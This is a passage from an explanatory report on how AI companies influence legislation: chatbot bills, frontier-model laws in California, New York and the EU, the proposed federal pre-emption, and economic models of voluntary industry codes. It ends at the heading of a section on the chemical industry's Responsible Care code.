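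Colorado's record has a similar gap. No technology company spoke at the March House hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1263* (2026). The Colorado Hospital Association asked for amendments, and the House then exempted many health providers. It also exempted theme-park chatbots, although nobody from a theme park spoke. Companies can make requests in writing or in private, so a list of speakers doesn't reliably show who wanted a clause.

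### California's bills and the consumer groups' model

Companies had more success in California in 2025, when legislators considered two chatbot bills. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. SB 243 required disclosures, a suicide protocol and some safeguards for minors. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that several trade groups opposed both bills at first, then backed SB 243 as the alternative after its author agreed to weaken it.

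The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support days before the final vote, objecting that the amendments had removed outside audits and exempted some video games and smart speakers. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the state's paediatricians' association also withdrew their support, and the paediatricians warned that the bill could set "a harmful precedent for other states". Oregon's 2026 law has exemptions for both kinds of product, but its video-game exemption does not apply if the game's character discusses subjects such as self-harm.

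The evidence of influence is fairly strong here, because the industry's position changed along with the text. The companies' influence is harder to separate from the governor's, because two people briefed on the talks also told Lima-Strong that Governor Gavin Newsom's office had been consulted on recent amendments. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, defended the compromise, arguing that no protections would exist without a majority and the governor's signature. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025.

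Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of that year, compared with about $94,000 for Common Sense. These totals cover many bills. The trade groups' objection to AB 1064 was again about its definition, which Chamber of Progress said would cover almost any AI tool, including those teachers use.

Common Sense later joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot initiative on chatbot protections for minors. Critics saw the initiative as a way to avoid stricter state rules, so support from a children's group does not always mean that a proposal is strong.

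Consumer groups also write model bills. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* treats chatbots as products whose makers are responsible for the harm they cause. The federation wrote it with EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and more than 70 organisations endorsed it. By February 2026, legislators in Arizona and Vermont had introduced bills based on it, and the three groups were talking to lawmakers in eight other states, according to Bloomberg Government.

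A text comparison would probably find as much copying in those two bills as in the six that Transformer described. But the consumer groups published their draft under their own names, so a legislator in Vermont can look up who wrote it and what they want. Nobody has publicly claimed the wording that Colorado, Hawaii and Arizona share.

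## Which models count as frontier, and who may regulate them

While chatbot laws cover products that companies already offer to the public, a smaller group of laws covers companies that train the most capable general models, often called frontier models, whatever products those companies sell. These laws deal with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can observe such dangers in advance, so legislators have mostly picked something easier to measure, and each measure leaves out different developers.

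### Computing power, cost, revenue and harm

Laws most often identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The American laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (additions and multiplications). A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and a regulator can check it against the chips the developer used. But the number doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and as engineers find more efficient training methods, a new model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it.

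A threshold in dollars spares developers with small budgets, but it also exempts larger models as chips get cheaper. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if it took both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. If the price of 10²⁶ operations fell from $100 million to $25 million, a developer could perform four times as many operations before the law applied, without legislators voting for the change. Inside Global Tech notes that a state agency could have adjusted the bill's computing figure from 2027 but not its dollar figure, which would have risen with inflation.

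Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, and it has little to do with what its model can do.

Defining frontier models by the harm they could cause comes closest to what legislators care about. An early text of SB 1047, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, defined a "hazardous capability" as one that made certain harms much easier to cause, such as $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such a definition could cover a small but dangerous model, but it can't be applied until someone, usually the developer, has tested the model. Later American laws therefore use numerical thresholds to decide which developers have duties, and describe the harms those developers must guard against.

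| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
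| California SB 53, 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | All: a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days. Larger developers: publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours, no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million |
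| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Mostly the same as SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours. Larger developers also file ownership details and pay for the regulator | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can designate others | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

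### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 split the industry. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, supported it. Anthropic initially asked for changes.

Early drafts of the bill covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, so the compute threshold would have fallen as training became more efficient. Start-ups and developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, feared that the bill would eventually apply to them. Wiener dropped the performance test and added the $100 million condition. The change matched their objection, but it removed the only part of the definition that kept pace with the technology.

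The later changes concerned duties and enforcement. Wiener removed a planned state agency for frontier models, limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, and required developers to take "reasonable care", which Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, calls the default standard in common law. Anthropic had publicly asked for less enforcement before harm occurs, and Wiener said he had accepted amendments to address its concerns and those of others in the industry. The limit on penalties before harm is one of the few changes in AI law publicly attributed to a named company's concerns, and Anthropic was not trying to defeat the bill.

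Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (quoted in TechYes, *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that regulating frontier models was a job for the federal government. The two companies sold similar products and the bill would have bound both, so their interests as regulated companies can't fully explain why they disagreed.

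Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of computing thresholds, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties.

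Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. SB 53 does not ban the release of a dangerous model or require a built-in shutdown. An earlier text would have required outside audits from 2030, a date that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said would give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The audit requirement was removed before the final vote. Another late change broadened the definition of a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

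Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law grants a small part of that request by letting the state accept incident reports made under federal rules instead of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict.

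Anthropic's support for SB 53 may have been sincere, but the law required little of the company. The largest developers had already published the kind of safety frameworks it requires, so it mainly turned their own practice into a duty for competitors. A company that does more than its rivals has a commercial reason to want a legal minimum, though the public can still benefit from that minimum.

### New York copies California

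New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027. In her memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

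MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that much of the new text came from SB 53. The amendments slightly widened the law by removing the $100 million cost condition, but narrowed it much more by applying the main duties only above the $500 million revenue threshold. They also removed the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

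A less visible change narrowed what developers must report. The version that legislators passed counted the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* counts the theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign government copied a company's most dangerous model but had not yet used it, the company would probably not have to report the theft under that clause.

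Companies had long asked states for uniform rules, and New York's adoption of California's definitions fits that request. In her memorandum, Hochul attributed the change to vagueness in the bill, and the new definitions did make it clearer. But vagueness doesn't explain why the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York did not give way on everything, since it kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, while California allows 15 days.

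### Mistral and the three governments

The EU's dispute was about whether to regulate models at all. In autumn 2023, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, the general models that companies use to build other products. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" instead, through codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. Negotiations on this part of the AI Act nearly collapsed.

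Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had argued that the law should regulate products and leave the underlying models alone. One of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. The French and German governments both said that strict rules would hold back European firms while American ones kept their lead.

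The December 2023 compromise gave the three governments part of what they wanted. Most general-purpose models have only documentation and copyright duties, and open models are exempt from some of these. Binding safety duties start at 10²⁵ training operations, which at the time few models besides the largest American ones had reached. But the duties are statutory and carry fines, and a code of practice only helps companies show that they comply.

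O's role proves that Mistral had access to the French government, but it is weaker evidence of influence, since President Emmanuel Macron had wanted a national AI champion before Mistral existed. The argument about European independence looked less convincing in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft.

### Four invented developers

Suppose that 10²⁶ training operations cost $100 million. A rich laboratory with yearly revenue of $6 billion trains a model with 5×10²⁶ operations, for $500 million. A start-up with yearly revenue of $20 million uses 2×10²⁶ operations, for $200 million. A refiner takes an open model that another company trained with 2×10²⁶ operations, then spends $40 million improving it with 4×10²⁵ operations of its own. An efficient developer reaches similar capability with 8×10²⁴ operations, for $8 million.

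| Developer | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 and RAISE as amended | EU safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory | Covered | Covered | All duties | Covered |
| Start-up | Covered | Covered | Lighter duties, without fines | Covered |
| Refiner | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Efficient developer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only if the Commission designates the model |

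All the laws cover the rich laboratory, but their maximum fines vary greatly. A first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $50 million, and the EU's could reach $180 million. California's $1 million maximum is about an hour and a half of the laboratory's revenue.

The start-up has the same kind of model as the laboratory but little income. Under the amended RAISE Act it must publish a report when it releases a model, which mostly covers items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. If it only uses the model internally, it doesn't have to publish a report. It also doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must report incidents, but the clause on fines names only large developers, and SB 53 limits its fines in the same way.

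A start-up that can spend $200 million on one training run can probably afford to write a safety plan. The revenue threshold makes more sense for a university spin-off, but few of those will use 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

The refiner falls under SB 1047, which set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. In New York, a "frontier developer" must itself have used enough computing power to exceed the threshold, so the original developer's training run doesn't count against the refiner. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, or about 6.7×10²⁵ operations in this case.

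One reason to exempt refiners is that most of them make a model better at tasks like law or chemistry homework without adding danger. But a refiner can also remove a model's safeguards, using far less computing power than any of these thresholds. SB 1047 addressed this by keeping the original developer partly responsible for modified copies. Because Meta released open models, it had more to lose from this rule than OpenAI did.

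Only the EU can regulate a developer that builds a highly capable model with relatively little computing power, because the Commission may designate a model for its capabilities even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission first has to find out about the model, and the developer can contest the designation. A law that relies only on a numerical threshold is more predictable, but it exempts such a developer even if its model is known to be dangerous.

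### Pre-emption as an exemption

In American law, pre-emption means that a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject. For a company, it works like an exemption from a whole field of state law, including laws not yet written. If Congress barred state rules on hiring software, the invented hiring law would bind none of its 600 employers, however it defined its terms. Companies would no longer need to argue over the word "decide" in each state legislature.

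How much protection the public loses depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. The first proposal would have replaced them with almost nothing. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but would have kept laws that supported AI. It would have covered state laws on hiring, chatbots and frontier models.

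Companies also disagreed about the moratorium. Lobbyists for several of the largest technology firms supported it, while Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that it was too blunt. A five-year compromise collapsed, and in July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

The White House then tried to put the ban in a defence bill (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name.

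An executive order can't cancel a state law, so SB 53 still took effect in January 2026. But the order could make legislators more cautious, and a state that depends on broadband grants has more reason for caution than California.

### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, days after congressional aides toured technology companies in Austin. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the bill would pre-empt state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years, but spare general laws, common-law claims, and laws on using or deploying AI.

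The draft is much narrower than the moratorium, but it would end existing laws as well as block new ones. Its effect depends on what counts as "development". Companies decide during training what a model will refuse to do, so a rule about how a chatbot behaves can in practice be a rule about how to train it. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably be easier to preserve, but a law requiring changes to a model's training or testing before release would be harder to classify. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also raises the question of where development ends and deployment begins.

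In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which no longer uses the word "development" as the test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the bill's targets. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires yearly independent audits of the largest developers.

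| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Displaced | Displaced, if their duties count as "new" |
| California AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Displaced | Probably spared |
| California SB 942, on marking AI-generated content | Partly displaced | Probably spared |
| Oregon's chatbot law | Probably spared | Spared |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Duties of deployers spared, duties of developers unclear | Spared |
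| Length of the bar | Three years | No end date |

The June entries for AB 2013 and SB 942 follow a document from Trahan's office, as reported in Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The other entries are interpretations of the two texts. The word "new" in the July bill could by itself lead to a lawsuit, because California could argue that its duties date from 2025 and are not new, although the sponsors clearly intend them to count as new.

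The July bill protects more companies than it regulates. Its duties start at 10²⁶ operations, but its bar on state rules protects any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model. The efficient developer would therefore have no federal duties, and no state could require it to disclose its tests for catastrophic risk. The June draft had a similar gap for the hypothetical start-up, because even its lowest tier covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue.

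The July bill covers the start-up again, at the lowest tier. Heavier duties apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the heaviest start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a company that spends $5 billion on models and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it used those models every day in its own laboratory.

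The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs it to consider more efficient training methods, which would normally be a reason to lower the computing threshold. If training became ten times as efficient, a model with the capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵, and the department could not lower the threshold to cover it without a new law.

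For the largest companies, though, the July bill is stricter than any of the state laws, so it is only partly a victory for industry. A licensed outside body would have to assess their safety work continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that broke the order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

### Uniform rules or fifty sets

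The sponsors' main argument is that developers need one national standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* warns of "a patchwork of state regulations", and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the two sponsors' reasons for the June draft. A developer that trains one model for the whole country can't easily train a separate one for Illinois, so the strictest state may end up setting the rules for the other 49. Catastrophic risk is also a national problem, and federal agencies know things about weapons that a state insurance or emergency office does not.

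State laws currently differ less than the patchwork argument suggests. New York copied most of California's text, and the clearest remaining differences are in filing requirements, fines and reporting deadlines, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A company can satisfy both deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The argument is stronger about the future, because Illinois has added an audit requirement and other states are considering their own laws.

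Opponents of pre-emption reply that states acted while Congress did not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". If a weak federal law displaces stronger state laws and Congress then fails to update it, states cannot strengthen the rules themselves.

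Trahan herself makes many of the arguments against broad pre-emption. She writes that the moratorium would have erased the California and New York laws and prevented the Illinois one, and that California's law has not driven AI companies away. The second point is weak evidence, since the law has been in force for less than a year and requires little of them. Her own bill would displace the same three laws, but unlike the moratorium, it would replace them with federal duties, some of them stricter. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends mostly on the companies below the bill's thresholds and on the lack of an end date.

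### Waivers from financial regulators

A company can also get an exemption from a regulator after a law has passed. The CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency, has included a clause on "AI Innovation Labs" at the financial regulators. A bank or investment firm could propose a test of an AI product and ask its regulator to waive or modify certain rules during the test, if the firm offered another way to protect customers.

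Such waivers are useful because some rules assume that a person does the work, and a supervised test can show whether software does it safely. But a company applies privately for a waiver that covers only itself, so competitors and customers may not learn what it asked for. Influence would also be harder to trace than in a statute, which goes through drafts and votes. Much depends on whether the regulator publishes its reasons and the test results.

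### Election money and the next Congress

The split over SB 1047 carried into the 2026 elections, where AI companies and investors funded opposing groups, partly to affect these choices. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise unlimited sums, got its early money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single, light national standard and campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

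Pro-industry groups did badly in November. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, while groups favouring safety rules did well. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a column by the journalist Casey Newton, says that Musk and the pro-AI groups got almost nothing for their money.

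These results are weak evidence of how much the money changed legislation. Hashim thinks the issue of AI decided few votes outside some local races, so the safety groups may have backed candidates who would have won anyway in a Democratic wave. Campaign money can also affect legislation without winning a race, if a legislator drops a bill for fear of becoming the next target. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid now, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how many bills legislators have chosen not to write because of that fear.

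No federal law sets general safety duties for frontier developers or pre-empts the state laws. Dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

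Trahan is already rewriting the bill. Her new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, require reports of near misses, and let the government order corrections or pause a model when a developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk. Hashim expects a stronger bill with narrower pre-emption to pass early in 2027.

Democrats will still need Republican votes. Hashim's count the day after the election gave them up to 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House, but they would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that President Trump keeps that veto, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described his White House as sceptical of strict requirements for companies. Companies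 and many Republicans want pre-emption more than any other concession, so Democrats may have to accept some of it to get safety duties signed into law.

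## What voluntary codes are and why industries write them

Federal pre-emption would spare companies a set of state laws, but companies can sometimes avoid laws at every level by adopting their own rules before a legislature acts. A voluntary code is a set of rules of conduct that companies adopt without a legal duty to do so. Voluntary codes differ in who sets the rules and who can enforce them.

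### From a promise to a backed code

The simplest arrangement is a commitment by one company. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives the example of Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, which announced that it would become carbon neutral by 2012. The government promises nothing in return and may legislate at any time, and the company is usually free to withdraw its promise.

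Trade association codes, which apply to an association's members, are rare. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written environmental codes by the early 2000s. The forestry association made its code a condition of membership, while the textile association made its code optional, and about a third of its members took part. Associations depend on their members' dues, so they hesitate to demand much of them.

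In a negotiated agreement, companies and a government settle the commitments together, and the government usually holds off on legislating. The European Commission made such agreements with European, Japanese and Korean carmakers to cut carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. In the United States, it is more common for an agency to set the goals and invite companies to sign up. Many AI commitments also came out of talks with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists examples, including the White House commitments of 2023 and the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

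In co-regulation, industry helps write a code that a statute or regulator backs. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) describes a range from private arrangements without legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces, and co-regulation is closer to the second. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is an example, because the AI Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign the code.

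The arrangement a code belongs to doesn't show how demanding it is. Nash ranks codes by their ambition and, separately, by how reliably they lead to action. The second scale runs from declaring a commitment, through adopting a policy, setting targets and undergoing audits, to publishing results. The textile code and the chemical distributors' code are about equally ambitious, since both ask members to look after their products after they leave the factory. But a textile firm only has to describe how it has worked with suppliers and customers, while a chemical distributor must stop selling to customers whose practices conflict with the code.

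### Why a code can work as lobbying

A credible code can remove the case for a law. The technical director of the American home appliance association once said, "The alternative to government regulation is judicious self-regulation." *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) quotes him alongside a 1995 newspaper report that six large Wall Street firms had tightened their controls on selling derivatives to head off legal restrictions. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy made a similar offer on the AI industry's behalf when they proposed codes of conduct for AI models in place of binding duties.

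A law can also take its wording from a code. California's SB 53 drew in a similar way on the safety frameworks that the largest AI developers had already published. In court, a company accused of causing damage can cite its participation in a code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Where a statute demands "reasonable care", as Colorado's 2024 AI act did, an industry that writes the accepted practice may help define what the law requires of it.

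This kind of influence is harder to trace than a copied amendment. If a code succeeds, there may be no bill to compare with lobbying letters. The best evidence would be a legislator's statement that she dropped a bill because of the code.

### A reputation that competitors share

One reason competing companies adopt the same restraints is that the public often can't tell them apart. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in March 1989, public opinion of the whole oil industry fell, and the American Petroleum Institute launched an environmental code the next year. Around the same time, American forestry companies commissioned polls and learned that about 55% of people thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. The board of their trade association concluded that public relations alone would not help.

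Nash thinks this explains which industries write codes. Chemicals, oil and wood pulp mostly go to other manufacturers, so the public hears about the accidents but doesn't see the benefits. Patients can feel drugs working, and the drug industry had no plans for a code even though a 1998 study estimated that side effects killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. The textile firms instead wanted to stand out from foreign competitors when selling to brands such as Levi's.

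When companies share a reputation, each has reason to want a code but also to let others pay for it. If nine refineries spend money on safety, the tenth benefits from the industry's better reputation without spending anything. A very large company may spend the money anyway, because its own reputation makes up so much of the industry's.

Many economists argue that a code without penalties will fail because of adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that the code attracts poor performers who gain from its good name. It arises if the association can't turn bad companies away and outsiders can't see how members perform. Moral hazard is the temptation to neglect a promise when nobody can see whether it is kept, and it can affect companies that joined in good faith. King and Lenox compare a code to a smoke screen because, without one, each company would respond to public pressure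 in its own way, and the differences would help outsiders pick out the worst. Associations also have few penalties available, because antitrust law restricts the punishments that competitors can agree to impose on each other, and a member who dislikes a penalty can resign.

Other scholars think that informal pressure can replace penalties. An executive whose company lags behind may feel ashamed in front of other chief executives, even behind closed doors. A code can also change what managers regard as normal, and companies may learn from each other at its meetings, for example about a cheaper way to handle waste. Shame works only if somebody knows which companies are lagging, and shared know-how helps only with improvements that pay for themselves, which companies might have made anyway. Changes in norms are the hardest to observe. The two camps disagree about whether members of a code without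 penalties will improve faster than non-members. King and Lenox tested this on the chemical industry's code, and the results favoured the pessimists.

A middle position is that customers do the punishing. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* argues that self-governance seems to work only when big customers insist on it and their suppliers have high fixed costs and thin margins, and so can't afford to lose the account. This would explain why the textile code appealed mainly to firms that sold to demanding brands.

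### When a campaign is not worth its cost

None of these theories says how strict a code will be. Maxwell and colleagues answer that question by treating a code as a way to keep opponents from organising. In their model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to pay for a campaign. If they do, both sides lobby, and the balance of pressure determines how much more the law requires. The companies then produce and sell their goods. Because the companies can foresee all this, they cut just enough pollution to satisfy one equation:

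value of the voluntary cut = value of the total cut after a campaign − cost of the campaign

Once the companies' voluntary cut is large enough, consumers gain nothing by campaigning for a law. The companies make the cut only if it would cost them less than the law and the fight over it.

Suppose cutting each unit of pollution costs an industry $1 million and is worth $2 million to local residents. If the industry does nothing, residents can spend $30 million on a campaign and win a law requiring a cut of 40 units, while the industry spends $10 million opposing them. After campaign spending, the residents gain $50 million and the industry loses $50 million.

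A voluntary cut of 25 units would also be worth $50 million to residents, but it would not be enough to prevent a campaign. In the model, each unit cut voluntarily reduces what the law would add by less than one unit, so a campaign would now lead to a larger total cut. Suppose that total is 44 units and the campaign costs the same as before. Residents would gain $88 million from the cuts and spend $30 million on the campaign, leaving them with $58 million, so the industry must cut 29 units to keep them from campaigning. Residents end up $8 million better off than under the law, and the industry saves $21 million. Pollution is higher than the law would have allowed, but the two sides avoid spending $40 million on the fight.

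The size of the cut depends on how expensive it is to campaign, if the other numbers stay the same.

| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary cut | Residents' gain with the code | Residents' gain if there were no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 39 units | $78 million | $70 million |
| $30 million | 29 units | $58 million | $50 million |
| $60 million | 14 units | $28 million | $20 million |
| $90 million | None | Nothing | Nothing, because no campaign is worthwhile |

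Cheaper campaigns therefore lead to stricter codes, up to a point. If campaigning becomes very cheap, the pollution cut needed to prevent a campaign may cost companies more than the law would, and they may give up on the code. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should be careful about subsidising consumer campaigns and should let competitors coordinate on pollution cuts. Both recommendations depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

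One assumption is that the code doesn't weaken the campaign. If supporters decide the problem is solved and stop donating, a campaign might reach a total of only 32 units. The industry could then prevent it with a cut of 17, and residents would get $34 million, $16 million less than without a code. Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge that consumers could lose this way and set a condition that rules it out.

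The model also leaves out anyone who can't join the campaign. Suppose people downwind value each unit cut at $4 million but have no say. The law would have cut 11 more units than the code, which would be worth $44 million to them. That is more than the $29 million the code saves residents and the industry together, so the code leaves society as a whole worse off.

The assumption that matters most for AI is probably that the voluntary cut is binding, for example because the company has built it into its equipment. If the company can quietly drop its promise after the campaign ends, the promise gives campaigners very little.

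Self-regulation can also weaken a regulator's position when negotiating agreements with companies. Fleckinger and Glachant model a regulator who can seek an agreement with a company but must work to get a law passed if the talks fail. If the company first makes some improvements on its own, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into passing it. This weakens the threat of a law, so the company gets an easier agreement. In the model, self-regulation then makes society worse off, although it makes society better off when negotiated agreements aren't possible. The result assumes that the regulator's effort affects the chance that a law passes. If effort affects only how strict the law is, self-regulation doesn't change welfare. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a different tradeoff, in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays regulation.

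Maxwell and colleagues tested their main prediction on 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated in the United States. Releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, which the paper uses as a measure of the threat of regulation. The analysis accounted for income, population and the possibility that pollution itself affects membership, but states with many conservationists may differ in other ways that reduce pollution. The data also begin in 1987, when a federal law first required factories to report their releases, so the earlier trend is unknown. If that law made campaigning easier, as Maxwell and colleagues believe, then mandatory disclosure was a large part of the reason for the voluntary cuts.

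### Whether a code lowers support for a law

The model depends on people asking for less regulation when companies act first. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

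Activists and officials reacted in the same direction as voters, although they should be harder to reassure. The experiments are good evidence that a code can change what people want from government, but weaker evidence that it stops laws, because whether a bill passes also depends on lobbying, elections and events. They also don't show whether the respondents were misled. If companies have already fixed part of a problem, a strict law would achieve less, so it is reasonable to want it less. That would be a mistake only if the programme achieved less than people thought.

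The public seems to start out preferring that government regulate AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which respondents, on average, preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. They clearly wanted government in charge of AI in policing but had no clear preference about who should oversee AI in the workplace, so an industry code might meet less resistance there. The experiment did not test whether a company's promises would change these preferences.

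### Questions to ask of any code

- Who wrote it? Executives of member companies usually sit on a trade association's board, so the people who set the rules also pay for obeying them.
- Whom does it cover? The companies that stay out may be the ones causing the harm, and a code that covers only willing companies can still make the whole industry look responsible.
- Who verifies compliance? A company may assess itself, or its association or an independent third party may do so. Verifiers may also look only at whether a procedure exists and never at whether it works.
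- What is the sanction? Expulsion hurts only if membership is worth something. A stronger possibility is a report to a regulator, which the nuclear industry's own safety body has twice made about its members.
- Do outside data exist? Without figures that the association doesn't control, nobody can compare members with non-members, or either with their own past.
- Does a legal threat stand behind it, and will it last? A code written while a bill is pending may weaken once the bill dies, unless members have already made changes that would be expensive to reverse.

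## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code

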